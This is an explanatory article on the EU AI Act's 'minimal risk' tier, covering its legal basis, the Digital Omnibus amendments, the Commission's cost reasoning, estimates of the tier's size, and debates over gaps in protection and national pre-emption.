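# The "minimal risk" tier of the EU AI Act

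## What the minimal-risk tier is and what the law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, which proposed the Act, illustrates its risk tiers as a pyramid. A few prohibited practices are at the top, followed by closely regulated "high-risk" systems and then systems with disclosure duties. The bottom tier, "minimal or no risk", covers all other AI systems, which the Commission says are the vast majority.

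The minimal-risk tier covers AI systems that fit none of the Act's other categories. No authority assigns a system to it, so a company has to check the other categories itself. Few rules apply to the tier, and some are new because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

Most duties in the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Their duties depend on which provisions apply to the system.

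| Provision | What it catches | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Listed practices, such as social scoring and (since the Omnibus) making intimate images of real people without their consent | Ban | 2 February 2025; for intimate images, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 6(2) and Annex III | Listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 |
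| Article 6(1) and Annex I | Products that need a third-party check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, and their safety components | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50 | Chatbots, generators of synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Disclosure or marking | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| None of these | All other AI systems | AI literacy under Article 4 | 2 February 2025 |

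A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run. It places duties on the model's maker, so a simple tool that runs on such a model can still be in the minimal-risk tier.

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The amended text is easiest to read in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition. A provider classifying a product seldom has to work out either the likelihood or the severity, because the legislature weighed the risk in advance for whole types of system. The provider instead compares the product with lists of practices, product laws and uses. An individual system's risk matters mainly under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in Annex III areas that pose no significant risk of harm.

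The Act does not define minimal risk. In *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), the legal scholar Gil Gasiola observed that high risk is the only level the Act explicitly defines. Article 1(2), which lists the Act's contents, has entries for prohibitions, high-risk systems and transparency rules for "certain AI systems", but none for the remaining systems. The four-level scheme is the Commission's interpretation of the Act. Gasiola also objected that the transparency category is not a risk level, because Article 50 applies alongside the other rules. For example, a high-risk system that interacts with people is subject to both Article 50 and the high-risk rules.

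Because the tier labels are loose, sources differ on which systems belong in which tier. *Risk levels*, a web page by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, places "the majority of commercial AI applications", including recommendation algorithms, in the limited-risk tier. But Article 50 has no duty aimed specifically at recommendation algorithms, and the Commission places most AI in the minimal-risk tier.

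### Where the tiers came from

The idea of a bottom level without special rules is older than the Act. The German Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body set up by the federal government in July 2018, proposed ranking algorithmic systems on five levels of "criticality", meaning potential for harm. The commission judged criticality by the likelihood and severity of harm, much as Article 3(2) now defines risk. Severity depended on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. It could also matter whether the state or a private company ran the system, and how much market power the company had.

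Level 1 was for applications with "zero or negligible potential for harm", which would need no special oversight and would have to meet only the general quality requirements that apply to any product. At Level 2, for applications with "some potential for harm", operators would have to label the system and publish a risk assessment. Level 3 might require a licence, Level 4 constant supervision through a live interface, and Level 5 a complete or partial ban. The experts wanted the scheme in a new EU regulation.

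In February 2020, about four months after the experts presented their report, the European Commission cited the German plan in its White Paper on AI. The Commission listed it with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system as a sign that national approaches might split the EU's market. The White Paper proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications and voluntary ones for the rest, instead of adopting the German plan's five levels. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the German think tank cep, Hoffmann credited this approach with avoiding the negative effects of strict regulation. The Commission's impact assessment for the Act, which Gil Gasiola quotes, had the same design, with binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

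The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's April 2021 proposal named three levels: unacceptable risk, which was banned; high risk; and "low or minimal risk", which covered systems with disclosure duties as well as systems with none. By November, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) listed "limited risk" as a separate level and kept "low or minimal risk" for the level below. In *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, a guide to the Act's visual aids, the third band is "low risk" and the green base is "minimal or no risk".

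The same guide describes the Commission's pyramid as closely aligned with the German one. The diagrams do look alike, but the bottom levels are defined differently. A system was placed on the German Level 1 because someone had judged its potential for harm to be negligible, whereas a system falls to the base of the EU pyramid because no list mentions it. Some of the systems at the EU base would probably have been on the German Level 2, and their operators would have had to publish a risk assessment.

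### A spam filter and a CV sorter

An email spam filter is the simplest case to take through the Act, one provision at a time.

The first step is to apply Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore covers a spam filter that has learned from messages users marked as junk, but not one that blocks a hand-typed list of addresses. The remaining steps concern the filter that learns.

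None of the practices banned in Article 5 resembles sorting mail. Article 6(1) could apply to a filter that comes with a phone, because phones are radio equipment, which Annex I covers, but only if the filter is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A new Article 6(1a) also rules out systems that serve solely for things like user assistance, service efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, which misfiling a newsletter would not.

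The next check is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Filtering junk mail falls under none of them. Article 50 doesn't apply either, because the filter does not hold conversations, generate text or images, or detect emotions. No other checks remain, so the filter is in the minimal-risk tier.

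If a company trains the same kind of classifier, a program that sorts texts into two groups, to filter job applications, Article 6(2) makes the system high-risk because Annex III includes AI systems intended to analyse and filter job applications. The code may be identical, but the intended purpose is different. Under Article 3(12), that purpose depends on what the provider has written in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply, because it does not cover systems that profile people.

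A system can also change category after its sale. Under Article 25, an employer who buys a general text classifier and uses it to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original maker must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Omnibus introduced a fine for failing to do so. The maker is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the terms of use should be enough.

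### What still binds the bottom tier

The Act requires nothing for some minimal-risk systems. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. On that wording, the Act imposes no duties for an open-source spam filter. Someone who filters only private mail is also not a deployer under the Act.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to minimal-risk systems. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who ran AI systems for them. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped this duty and had the Commission and the member states foster literacy instead. The final law is a compromise.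 Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission and the member states must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the European Union justified the change by saying that the duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones, and that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The change may not matter much, since the old duty was already one of effort and a company that does nothing is in breach under either version. The difference is that an inspector could once ask whether staff knew enough for the systems they ran, and can now ask only whether the company took real steps to help them learn.

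Whether the breach carries a penalty depends on who commits it. Article 99 sets EU-wide ceilings on fines for prohibited practices, breaches of certain listed provisions, and giving authorities misleading information. Article 4 is not one of the listed provisions. But Article 99(1), as amended, requires each member state to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, which may include administrative fines, so for most companies the penalty depends on national law.

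The Omnibus made the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine the companies behind these systems for breaching any applicable provision, expressly including those missing from the Article 99 list. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large developer that neglects Article 4 when it builds a spam filter on its own language model therefore risks an EU fine, while a small firm that does the same with a filter it trained itself faces only whatever penalty national law provides.

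Everything else the Act has for this tier is optional. Article 95 requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct, in which companies commit to applying some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. A code may also cover the EU's ethics guidelines, energy use, AI literacy, inclusive design or the effects on vulnerable people. A company or an industry body can draw one up. These codes are separate from the Act's codes of practice, which help companies meet binding duties on general-purpose models and on marking AI-generated content. Article 95 sets no deadline for creating a code and no penalty if none exists. The Omnibus changed only the article's last paragraph, so that officials must now also consider the needs of "small mid-caps", companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized ones. The Commission's first evaluation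 of the codes is due by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also lets companies use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to address bias in minimal-risk systems. Checking whether a system treats an ethnic or religious group worse than others may require data on ethnicity or religion, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The 2024 Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) now extends it to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The company must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control access to it, share it with no one, delete it once the bias is corrected,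 and record why it was needed.

This is optional, as the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". That choice is striking because recital 9 gives the example of biased tools for scoring public permit and licence applications, which can shut certain groups out of public services. The legislature accepted that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate in ways that matter, but it allowed companies to look for bias rather than requiring them to.

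### Little difference before December 2027

As of December 2026, it makes little practical difference whether a system is high-risk or minimal-risk, because a high-risk CV sorter and a minimal-risk spam filter have the same standing duty under the Act, set out in Article 4. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities, and the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I products is 2 August 2028.

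Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the new start date for its high-risk duties stays exempt from them after that date, until its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, one unit lawfully on the market in time covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV sorter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches an equivalent product in January 2028 must meet all of them. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030.

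## The case for leaving most AI systems free of new duties

The Commission's case for leaving most AI systems free of new duties starts from how much the Act covers. Article 3(1) covers nearly all software that infers its outputs from its inputs, so a tumour detector, a spam filter and the computer opponent in a video game are all AI systems. The Commission wanted a broad definition. Its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the April 2021 proposal, built on a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, because that definition did not depend on any particular technique. It rejected a definition limited to a technology such as machine learning.

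With a definition this broad, any duty that applies to every AI system would cover a lot of harmless software. The maker of the video game would have to produce the same documentation as the maker of the tumour detector. The principle of proportionality in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union requires that EU action not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the Treaties' objectives. The EU's Court of Justice gives legislators wide discretion and usually strikes down a measure only when it is manifestly inappropriate, so broader duties might well have survived a court challenge. But the Commission has to justify its proposals as proportionate, and it compared the alternatives in some detail.

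### What it would cost to regulate everything

The impact assessment set out five options. The costs below are the Commission's maximum estimates for 2025 and include both meeting the requirements and verifying compliance.

| Option | Who has binding duties | Cost to AI suppliers | The Commission's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | No one, unless they choose the label | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | High-risk systems might not join |
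| 2. Separate laws for particular problems | Whoever each law covers | No estimate | Leaves other uses without protection |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems, with disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | €200 million to €600 million | Effective, but gives no incentive to systems just below the line |
| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes of conduct | As in Option 3 | As in Option 3, plus voluntary spending | Preferred |
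| 4. One law for all AI | Suppliers and users of every AI system | €4 billion to €6 billion | Disproportionate |

The figures come from a model of one average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The requirements on data, documentation and user information would cost its supplier at most about €10,800. Companies do some of this work anyway, so the Commission reduced the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000. It called this 4–5% of the development cost, although it is actually 3.5–4.1%. The Commission then applied 4–5% to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI in 2025, €65 billion, and estimated a total cost of about €3 billion for all AI systems. For Option 3, it took 5–15% of that total because it assumed that this share of AI applications would be high-risk.

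The remaining €1 billion to €3 billion under Option 4 is the cost of verification, which looks too high because it assumes that an outside assessor examines every AI system. Under Option 3, most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products could check their own compliance, and Option 4 was meant to extend the same rules to everyone. If Option 4 also allowed these self-checks, it would cost closer to €3 billion. That is still several times the cost of Option 3, but the gap comes almost entirely from the assumption that only 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk, since covering a tenth of all systems costs about a tenth as much.

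The extra cost matters less than how much protection it would buy. The European Commission accepted that Option 4 would protect people and improve enforcement more than any other option. It also conceded that risks "follow a continuous graduation from zero to extremely high", so some systems just below the high-risk line would carry real risks that only Option 4 covered with binding rules. But it objected that most of the additional systems posed little or no risk, and that many, such as industrial software, did not depend on public trust. Suppliers of these systems would pay the full cost for little or no benefit. Some would drop their products, and authorities would have to spread their inspectors across all AI.

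Compliance costs would burden small companies most. The Commission put the average value added by a micro-enterprise (a firm with fewer than ten employees) at €69,000 a year. Compliance for a single AI system would cost about a tenth of that. The Commission expected that the vast majority of small and medium-sized companies would have no new costs if duties applied only to high-risk systems.

The Commission also rejected a voluntary label for systems below the high-risk line. In its public consultation, 50.5% of respondents found such a label useful or very useful and 34% disagreed, and ministries from 14 member states had asked for one. The Commission worried that a label would be too complex and costly for small firms, and that buyers would confuse it with the CE mark on high-risk systems. Standards for so many kinds of product would also take a long time to write. It settled for codes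 of conduct without a label. A company that falsely claimed to follow a code would commit an unfair commercial practice.

This reasoning works well against Option 4, but that option is easy to argue against because it would apply the full high-risk regime even to spam filters. None of the five options included a light binding duty for all AI systems, or for a middle group like Level 2 of the German Data Ethics Commission's plan. The European Commission did consider disclosure duties for automated decisions that affect people, and for profiling and micro-targeting, but discarded them. Proportionality rules out heavy duties on harmless software, but it does not justify exempting every system below the high-risk line from any duty.

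The better reply to that objection is that other laws still apply. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *Artificial Intelligence*, says that companies can develop and use minimal-risk systems "subject to the existing legislation without additional legal obligations". A shop that trains a product recommender on customer records must still follow data protection and consumer law. The Commission relied on the same point when it dropped a possible ban on exploitative profiling and micro-targeting of voters and consumers. It expected data protection and consumer law to deal with the problem, along with the Digital Services Act, which was then a proposal for regulating online platforms.

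On its current page about the Act, the European Commission justifies the law by arguing that existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". Its example is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. That difficulty comes from how the systems work, so it can arise in any tier. The case for relying on older laws is therefore convincing where little is at stake, as with a spam filter, but weaker where a minimal-risk system affects something people care about.

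### How officials describe the tier

The Commission has been less careful in its publicity than in its impact assessment. In its April 2021 press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, the Commission said that the proposal "allows the free use" of minimal-risk systems, such as video games and spam filters, and "does not intervene here". Euronews (2021) reported that the rules "won't apply" to these systems. This was accurate at the time because the proposal contained no AI literacy duty.

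The wording became more emphatic when Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* gave minimal-risk systems a "free-pass and absence of obligations". Its examples of these systems included recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, in place of video games.

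On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, the Commission gave two sets of examples of minimal-risk systems. In its press release, which EUbusiness reproduced, it listed recommender systems and spam filters as systems that "face no obligations". In a news article from the same day, *AI Act enters into force* (2024), it listed spam filters and video games. The Commission gives the same two examples on its current page, where it writes that the Act "does not introduce rules" for systems "deemed minimal or no risk".

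The choice of example affects how reasonable the policy sounds. Few people would want a compliance file for the opponents in a video game. Recommender systems are a harder case because critics dispute that their risk is minimal. The word "deemed" is misleading, since no one has examined these systems and found them harmless.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, goes further, writing on its page about the Act that "most AI systems do not pose risks" and that AI-powered games and spam filters are "not regulated or affected" by the law. The first statement is too strong. Even a spam filter can hide a message from a hospital or a court, and under the Act's definition a small likelihood of moderate harm is still a risk.

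Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, groups customer service chatbots and personalised product suggestions with spam filters and computer games, as applications that "do not present particular risks" and have no rules or minimal ones, "such as transparency obligations". Further down the same page, it puts chatbots in the limited-risk tier. By the "vast majority" of AI systems, it therefore means the bottom two tiers together, while the Commission uses the same phrase for the bottom tier alone.

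"No obligations" has been wrong as a general description of the minimal-risk tier since the AI literacy duty began to apply in February 2025. The Commission's current page lists "AI literacy obligations" in its timeline, a few paragraphs below the statement that there are no rules. The official description would now be close to correct if the legislators had accepted the Commission's proposal to drop the duty for companies. The duty is light, so the error is minor, but a small firm that relies on the official summary could break the law by doing nothing.

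### How many systems are in the tier

The Commission has said since 2021 that the "vast majority" of AI systems are in the minimal-risk tier. Providers do not have to register these systems, so there is no official list of them, and the available figures are either assumptions or based on samples.

The best-known estimate comes from the impact assessment, in which the European Commission reasoned that high-risk applications would be exceptional and that "no more than 5% to 15% of all applications" should therefore face the requirements. The Commission acknowledged that legislators had not yet decided which uses to put on the high-risk list. The study behind the cost estimates used 10%, measured as a share of investment rather than of applications. In a critique of the impact assessment, the German member of the European Parliament Voss (2022) pointed to a brief admission in that study that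 "the actual proportion is unknown".

Later writers have treated the range as firmer than it was. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, gave it as 5–15% "of the EU AI market", which would normally mean a share of sales. That can differ a lot from a share of systems, since a hospital's diagnostic system may cost far more than a spam filter. The European Commission writes in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on its AI Act help site, that AI systems outside the other categories "remain unregulated", and that the estimate for these was 85% when it prepared the proposal. That number appears to be 100% minus the 15% upper bound. If so, it includes chatbots and deepfake generators, which do have duties, and it is too high for the minimal-risk tier if 15% of systems are high-risk.

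The set of systems that count as AI has also changed since 2021. Officials noted in the impact assessment that most AI systems at the time were rule-based. The final Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so some of the systems behind the original estimate probably no longer legally count as AI systems.

Two German studies classified actual products. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, an organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted more than 100 systems for business functions such as marketing or production. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives the number as 106, taken from a library of use cases that grew out of a project with Germany's economics ministry. The researchers worked from the draft texts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, so their results reflect how the law looked in March 2023.

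The appliedAI Institute for Europe published a newer study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, after the Act had entered into force. With Bavarian government funding, the institute used legal experts, a language model and manual checks to classify 628 German AI startups. It could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, it rated 48.3% low-risk, 26.3% subject to transparency duties and 25.4% high-risk, and it found no prohibited uses. The table shows these results as shares of all 628 startups to include the unclear cases.

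| Source | What the figures describe | High-risk | Transparency duties | Low or minimal risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | All AI applications, by assumption | 5–15% | Not separate | 85–95%, including transparency | None |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 business systems | 18% | Not separate | 42% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 628 startups | 23% | 23% | 43% | 11% |

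The two studies did not find a "vast majority" of systems in the lowest category, but their results do not refute the Commission's claim. The 2023 sample was a library of showcase projects, and the risk level of 40% of them was unclear. If all the unclear systems were low-risk, the low-risk share would be 82%; if all were high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%. In the startup study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe rated each company by its highest-risk use of AI, so a startup with one CV sorter and nine harmless tools counts as high-risk. This makes the high-risk share larger than it would be in a count of systems. Both samples also leave out most of the everyday software, from photo apps to games, that the Commission seems to have in mind.

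The Commission is probably right that most AI systems are not high-risk, but "vast majority" is a guess. The proportionality argument does not depend on it. If a quarter of all applications were high-risk, meeting the requirements would cost about €750 million by the Commission's method. That is more than the Commission forecast, but still a quarter of the cost of applying the requirements to all AI. The case for leaving the other three quarters free of new duties would be the same as before.

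None of these figures shows how many people the tier affects. Suppose a country has 100 AI systems. One ranks posts for 40 million people, and the other 99 are warehouse tools with 50 users each. The ranking system is 1% of the systems but reaches more than 99.9% of the users. The Commission planned to account for this difference when monitoring the Act by reporting serious incidents both as a share of applications and "as share of citizens concerned". It also warned that even a small company's software can affect millions of people, and gave that as a reason not to exempt small companies from the high-risk rules.

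## The case that the tier leaves real harms without rules

A system is in the minimal-risk tier because no list in the Act covers it, whether or not anyone has considered the harm it could do. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to this design, as did the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and others in 2021. If the legislators overlooked a harmful use, the company behind it has no safety duty under the Act. It need not test the system for bias, keep records or have a person check the results. The Act also sets no minimum standard for all AI systems that would cover uses missing from the lists. The AI literacy duty applies to every tier, but it concerns what staff know, and well-trained staff can still run a harmful system.

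### Parliament's principles for all AI systems

The European Parliament (2023) tried to add a minimum standard. Its June 2023 amendments to the Commission's proposal included a new Article 4a, which would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles. AI systems were to remain under human control, work safely and reliably, respect privacy and use sound data, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and benefit society and the environment. The principles would have applied to minimal-risk systems such as spam filters as well as high-risk ones such as CV sorters.

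The proposal's second paragraph let companies apply the principles through technical standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation", so an authority would have struggled to fine anyone for ignoring the principles.

Even this did not survive the negotiations with the Council. Recital 27 of the final Act lists seven similar principles from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, but it describes them as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Parliament had more success with another amendment from the same package, the AI literacy duty, which became Article 4. (The present Article 4a, on using sensitive data to look for bias, is unrelated.)

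### Four systems and the laws that cover them

Defenders of the tier reply that other EU laws still apply. Recital 166 describes one of them, the General Product Safety Regulation, as a "safety net" for AI in products that are not high-risk. That regulation requires consumer products to be safe, and manufacturers must analyse the risks and write technical documentation before selling them. This is close to the light, general duty for AI that the Commission's impact assessment never considered. But the regulation covers only the health and safety risks of consumer products.

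Defenders can also point to Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law. Each new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed.

Four kinds of system show how well these replies work. Only three of them belong in the minimal-risk tier.

| System | Place in the Act | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
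| Recommender system on a social network | Minimal-risk tier | Banned if it manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| Sleep or diet app with no medical purpose | Minimal-risk tier | Transparency tier if it chats with users; high-risk if it infers emotions from a face or voice |
| Tool that scores applications for building permits | Minimal-risk tier | High-risk if it scores applications for residence permits or essential public benefits |
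| "Nudification" app, which makes fake nude images of real people | Transparency tier, then banned from 2 December 2026 | Outside the ban if the person depicted has explicitly consented |

Recommender systems offer the best case for relying on other laws. The Commission called them minimal-risk in 2024, although the Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from recommender systems, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. In recital 32 of the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledged the platforms' "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". It made the Digital Services Act's assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI on these platforms, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. A separate risk assessment under the AI Act would mostly repeat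 the one required by the Digital Services Act.

The Digital Services Act applies these duties only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A video app with 40 million users, many of them teenagers, has to explain in its terms how it ranks videos, but neither law requires it to assess how the ranking affects its users. Parliament's 2023 amendments would have classified the recommender systems of the largest social networks as high-risk. That would have added duties for platforms that already had some under the Digital Services Act, but none for the smaller app.

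Health software can affect a person's body or mental health without legally being a medical device. The classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives the software, and EU medical device law excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. For example, a weight-loss app that learns from its users' behaviour and keeps lowering their calorie targets could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. If the maker sells it as a lifestyle product, it still falls in the minimal-risk tier, along with spam filters.

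Other laws protect the app's users fairly well. Data protection law restricts what the company may do with health data. The General Product Safety Regulation covers a smartwatch that runs the app, and arguably also an app sold on its own. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, so a user can claim compensation for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. Protection is weaker when only professionals use the software. If a care home's planning tool schedules too few staff at night, the residents bear the risk, but the tool is not a consumer product. Article 7 may not help either, because Annex III has no general area for health, only particular uses such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance.

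Permit and licence scoring, which the Omnibus gives as an example of harmful bias outside the high-risk category, is a harder case for defenders of the tier. The General Product Safety Regulation does not cover it, because a licensing office's software is not a consumer product and the harm is discrimination rather than a safety problem.

Data protection law helps. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on the score. Article 22 may therefore cover a permit-scoring tool if the official using it almost always follows the score. It does not apply if the official really weighs each case, even though a biased score can still influence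 the result. EU law also prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to services, but applicants who suspect it have to find evidence. The AI Act's right to an explanation would help them, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III.

The Commission could probably use Article 7 to add the scoring of permit applications to the high-risk uses in Annex III, since the annex already has an area for essential public services. It would have to show that a permit can be an essential service and that scoring applications is as risky as the uses already listed. That seems plausible for a licence that someone needs to earn a living.

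**Nudification apps** were subject to more duties on paper than the other three systems because they generate synthetic images. Article 50 requires providers to mark such images as artificial and deployers to disclose deepfakes. But for apps already on the market before August 2026, the marking duty began only on the day the Act banned them. Marking would have done little for the victims anyway, since a fake nude is still humiliating when it is labelled.

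The legislators acknowledged in recital 15 that making these images may already break other laws, including criminal law, but still saw "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". This is the clearest evidence against relying on other laws, because the legislators concluded that those laws were not enough for a severe and foreseeable harm.

The ban stops suppliers from offering apps made for this purpose, as well as general image generators that can readily produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse these requests. It does not cover a pupil who makes a fake of a classmate, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes private users, so criminal law has to deal with the pupil.

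The EU has since fixed the problem with a ban, as defenders can reasonably point out, but this required a new regulation because the Commission's power under Article 7 covers only Annex III. The ban took effect 28 months after the Act entered into force. Victims had to wait for the legislature to act, which is the weakness of a law that works through lists.

### Whether authorities can stop a system that is not high-risk

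The Act may still offer some protection if authorities can act against a dangerous system in any tier. *Recital 156* states that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk, although most systems have no specific duties. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a power on its own, so whether authorities have this power depends on *Article 79* and *Article 82*.

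Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. This applies in every tier, and the company must cooperate. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. But the Act places almost no requirements on a minimal-risk system. If the company has taken steps on AI literacy, the authority will usually find no breach and so have no grounds to order corrective action under Article 79.

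When a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 obliges the authority to make the company remove the risk. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus left that limit in place.

An Article 79 evaluation is still useful when a company has put its product in the wrong tier. An authority might find that a supposedly general text classifier comes with instructions for screening job applicants, or that a recommender system uses banned manipulation. It can then enforce the rules that should have applied from the start.

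Authorities might also be able to act under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which applies to AI systems too. Article 16 of that regulation requires them to act against a product that is liable to compromise its users' health or safety, and this ground is separate from non-compliance. On that reading, an authority could order changes to the weight-loss app even if the app broke no rule in the AI Act. A company could object that Article 82 would then have little purpose, and that the legislators deliberately limited that article to high-risk systems. The text supports both readings. Neither would help someone disadvantaged by a biased permit tool, because Article 16 does not mention fundamental rights as a separate ground. Authorities therefore have no clear power under the Act to correct a minimal-risk system that complies with it but harms people's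 rights.

### Whether member states can fill the gaps

Pre-emption may prevent a national parliament from filling one of these gaps with its own law. It occurs when an EU law stops member states from making their own rules on the same matter. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to replace differing national rules with common ones for the single market. Where such a law settles a matter completely, member states cannot add stricter rules, even if the EU's rule is mild.

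Whether member states can regulate minimal-risk systems themselves depends on how much the AI Act settles. They can if it settles only the rules for the systems on its lists, but if it settles the rules for AI systems in general, the absence of duties for minimal-risk systems is a deliberate EU decision that they must respect. Recital 1, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator*, supports the broader reading. According to the recital, the Act prevents national restrictions on "the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorises them. It authorises some, including national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. This explicit exception for workers suggests that there is none for consumers or permit applicants.

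Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that it might stop member states from regulating systems on which it imposed no duties. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article for the *Common Market Law Review*, makes a similar argument about the adopted law, describing it as occupying "virtually the entire policy space of AI systems" while placing substantive duties on only a small part of it. The Act can do this because its broad definition of AI widens the area in which national rules may be unlawful.

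An early test came in August 2024, when Italy sent the Commission its draft AI law, as member states must do with certain technical rules before adopting them. The draft allowed lawyers, accountants and other professionals to use AI only for supporting tasks, whatever the system's risk level. According to *AI Legislation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission responded by asking Italy to remove the restrictions on AI that was not high-risk. The Commission also wanted doctors to be required only to tell patients that they were using AI, without having to explain its benefits or how it reached decisions.

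These requests seem to have had less legal weight than that account suggests. In *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, Burelli (2025) found from an Italian parliamentary record that the Commission's formal objection of 4 November 2024 covered only the bill's preference for data centres in Italy and its requirement to label AI-generated content, which Article 50 already regulates. The objection therefore did not address whether a member state can regulate minimal-risk systems. The request about the professions did raise that question, and it shows how the Commission reads the Act, but it was not part of the formal objection.

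Italy's parliament mostly gave way. Agrati (2025) recounts in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* that the Senate deleted the labelling article and cut back the information given to patients. It kept the limit for professionals but softened the wording slightly, from AI use "permitted" only for supporting tasks to AI use "aimed at" them. Agrati thought the bill could still lead to infringement proceedings. The final law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), provides that it creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* traces this provision to the Commission's scrutiny of the draft.

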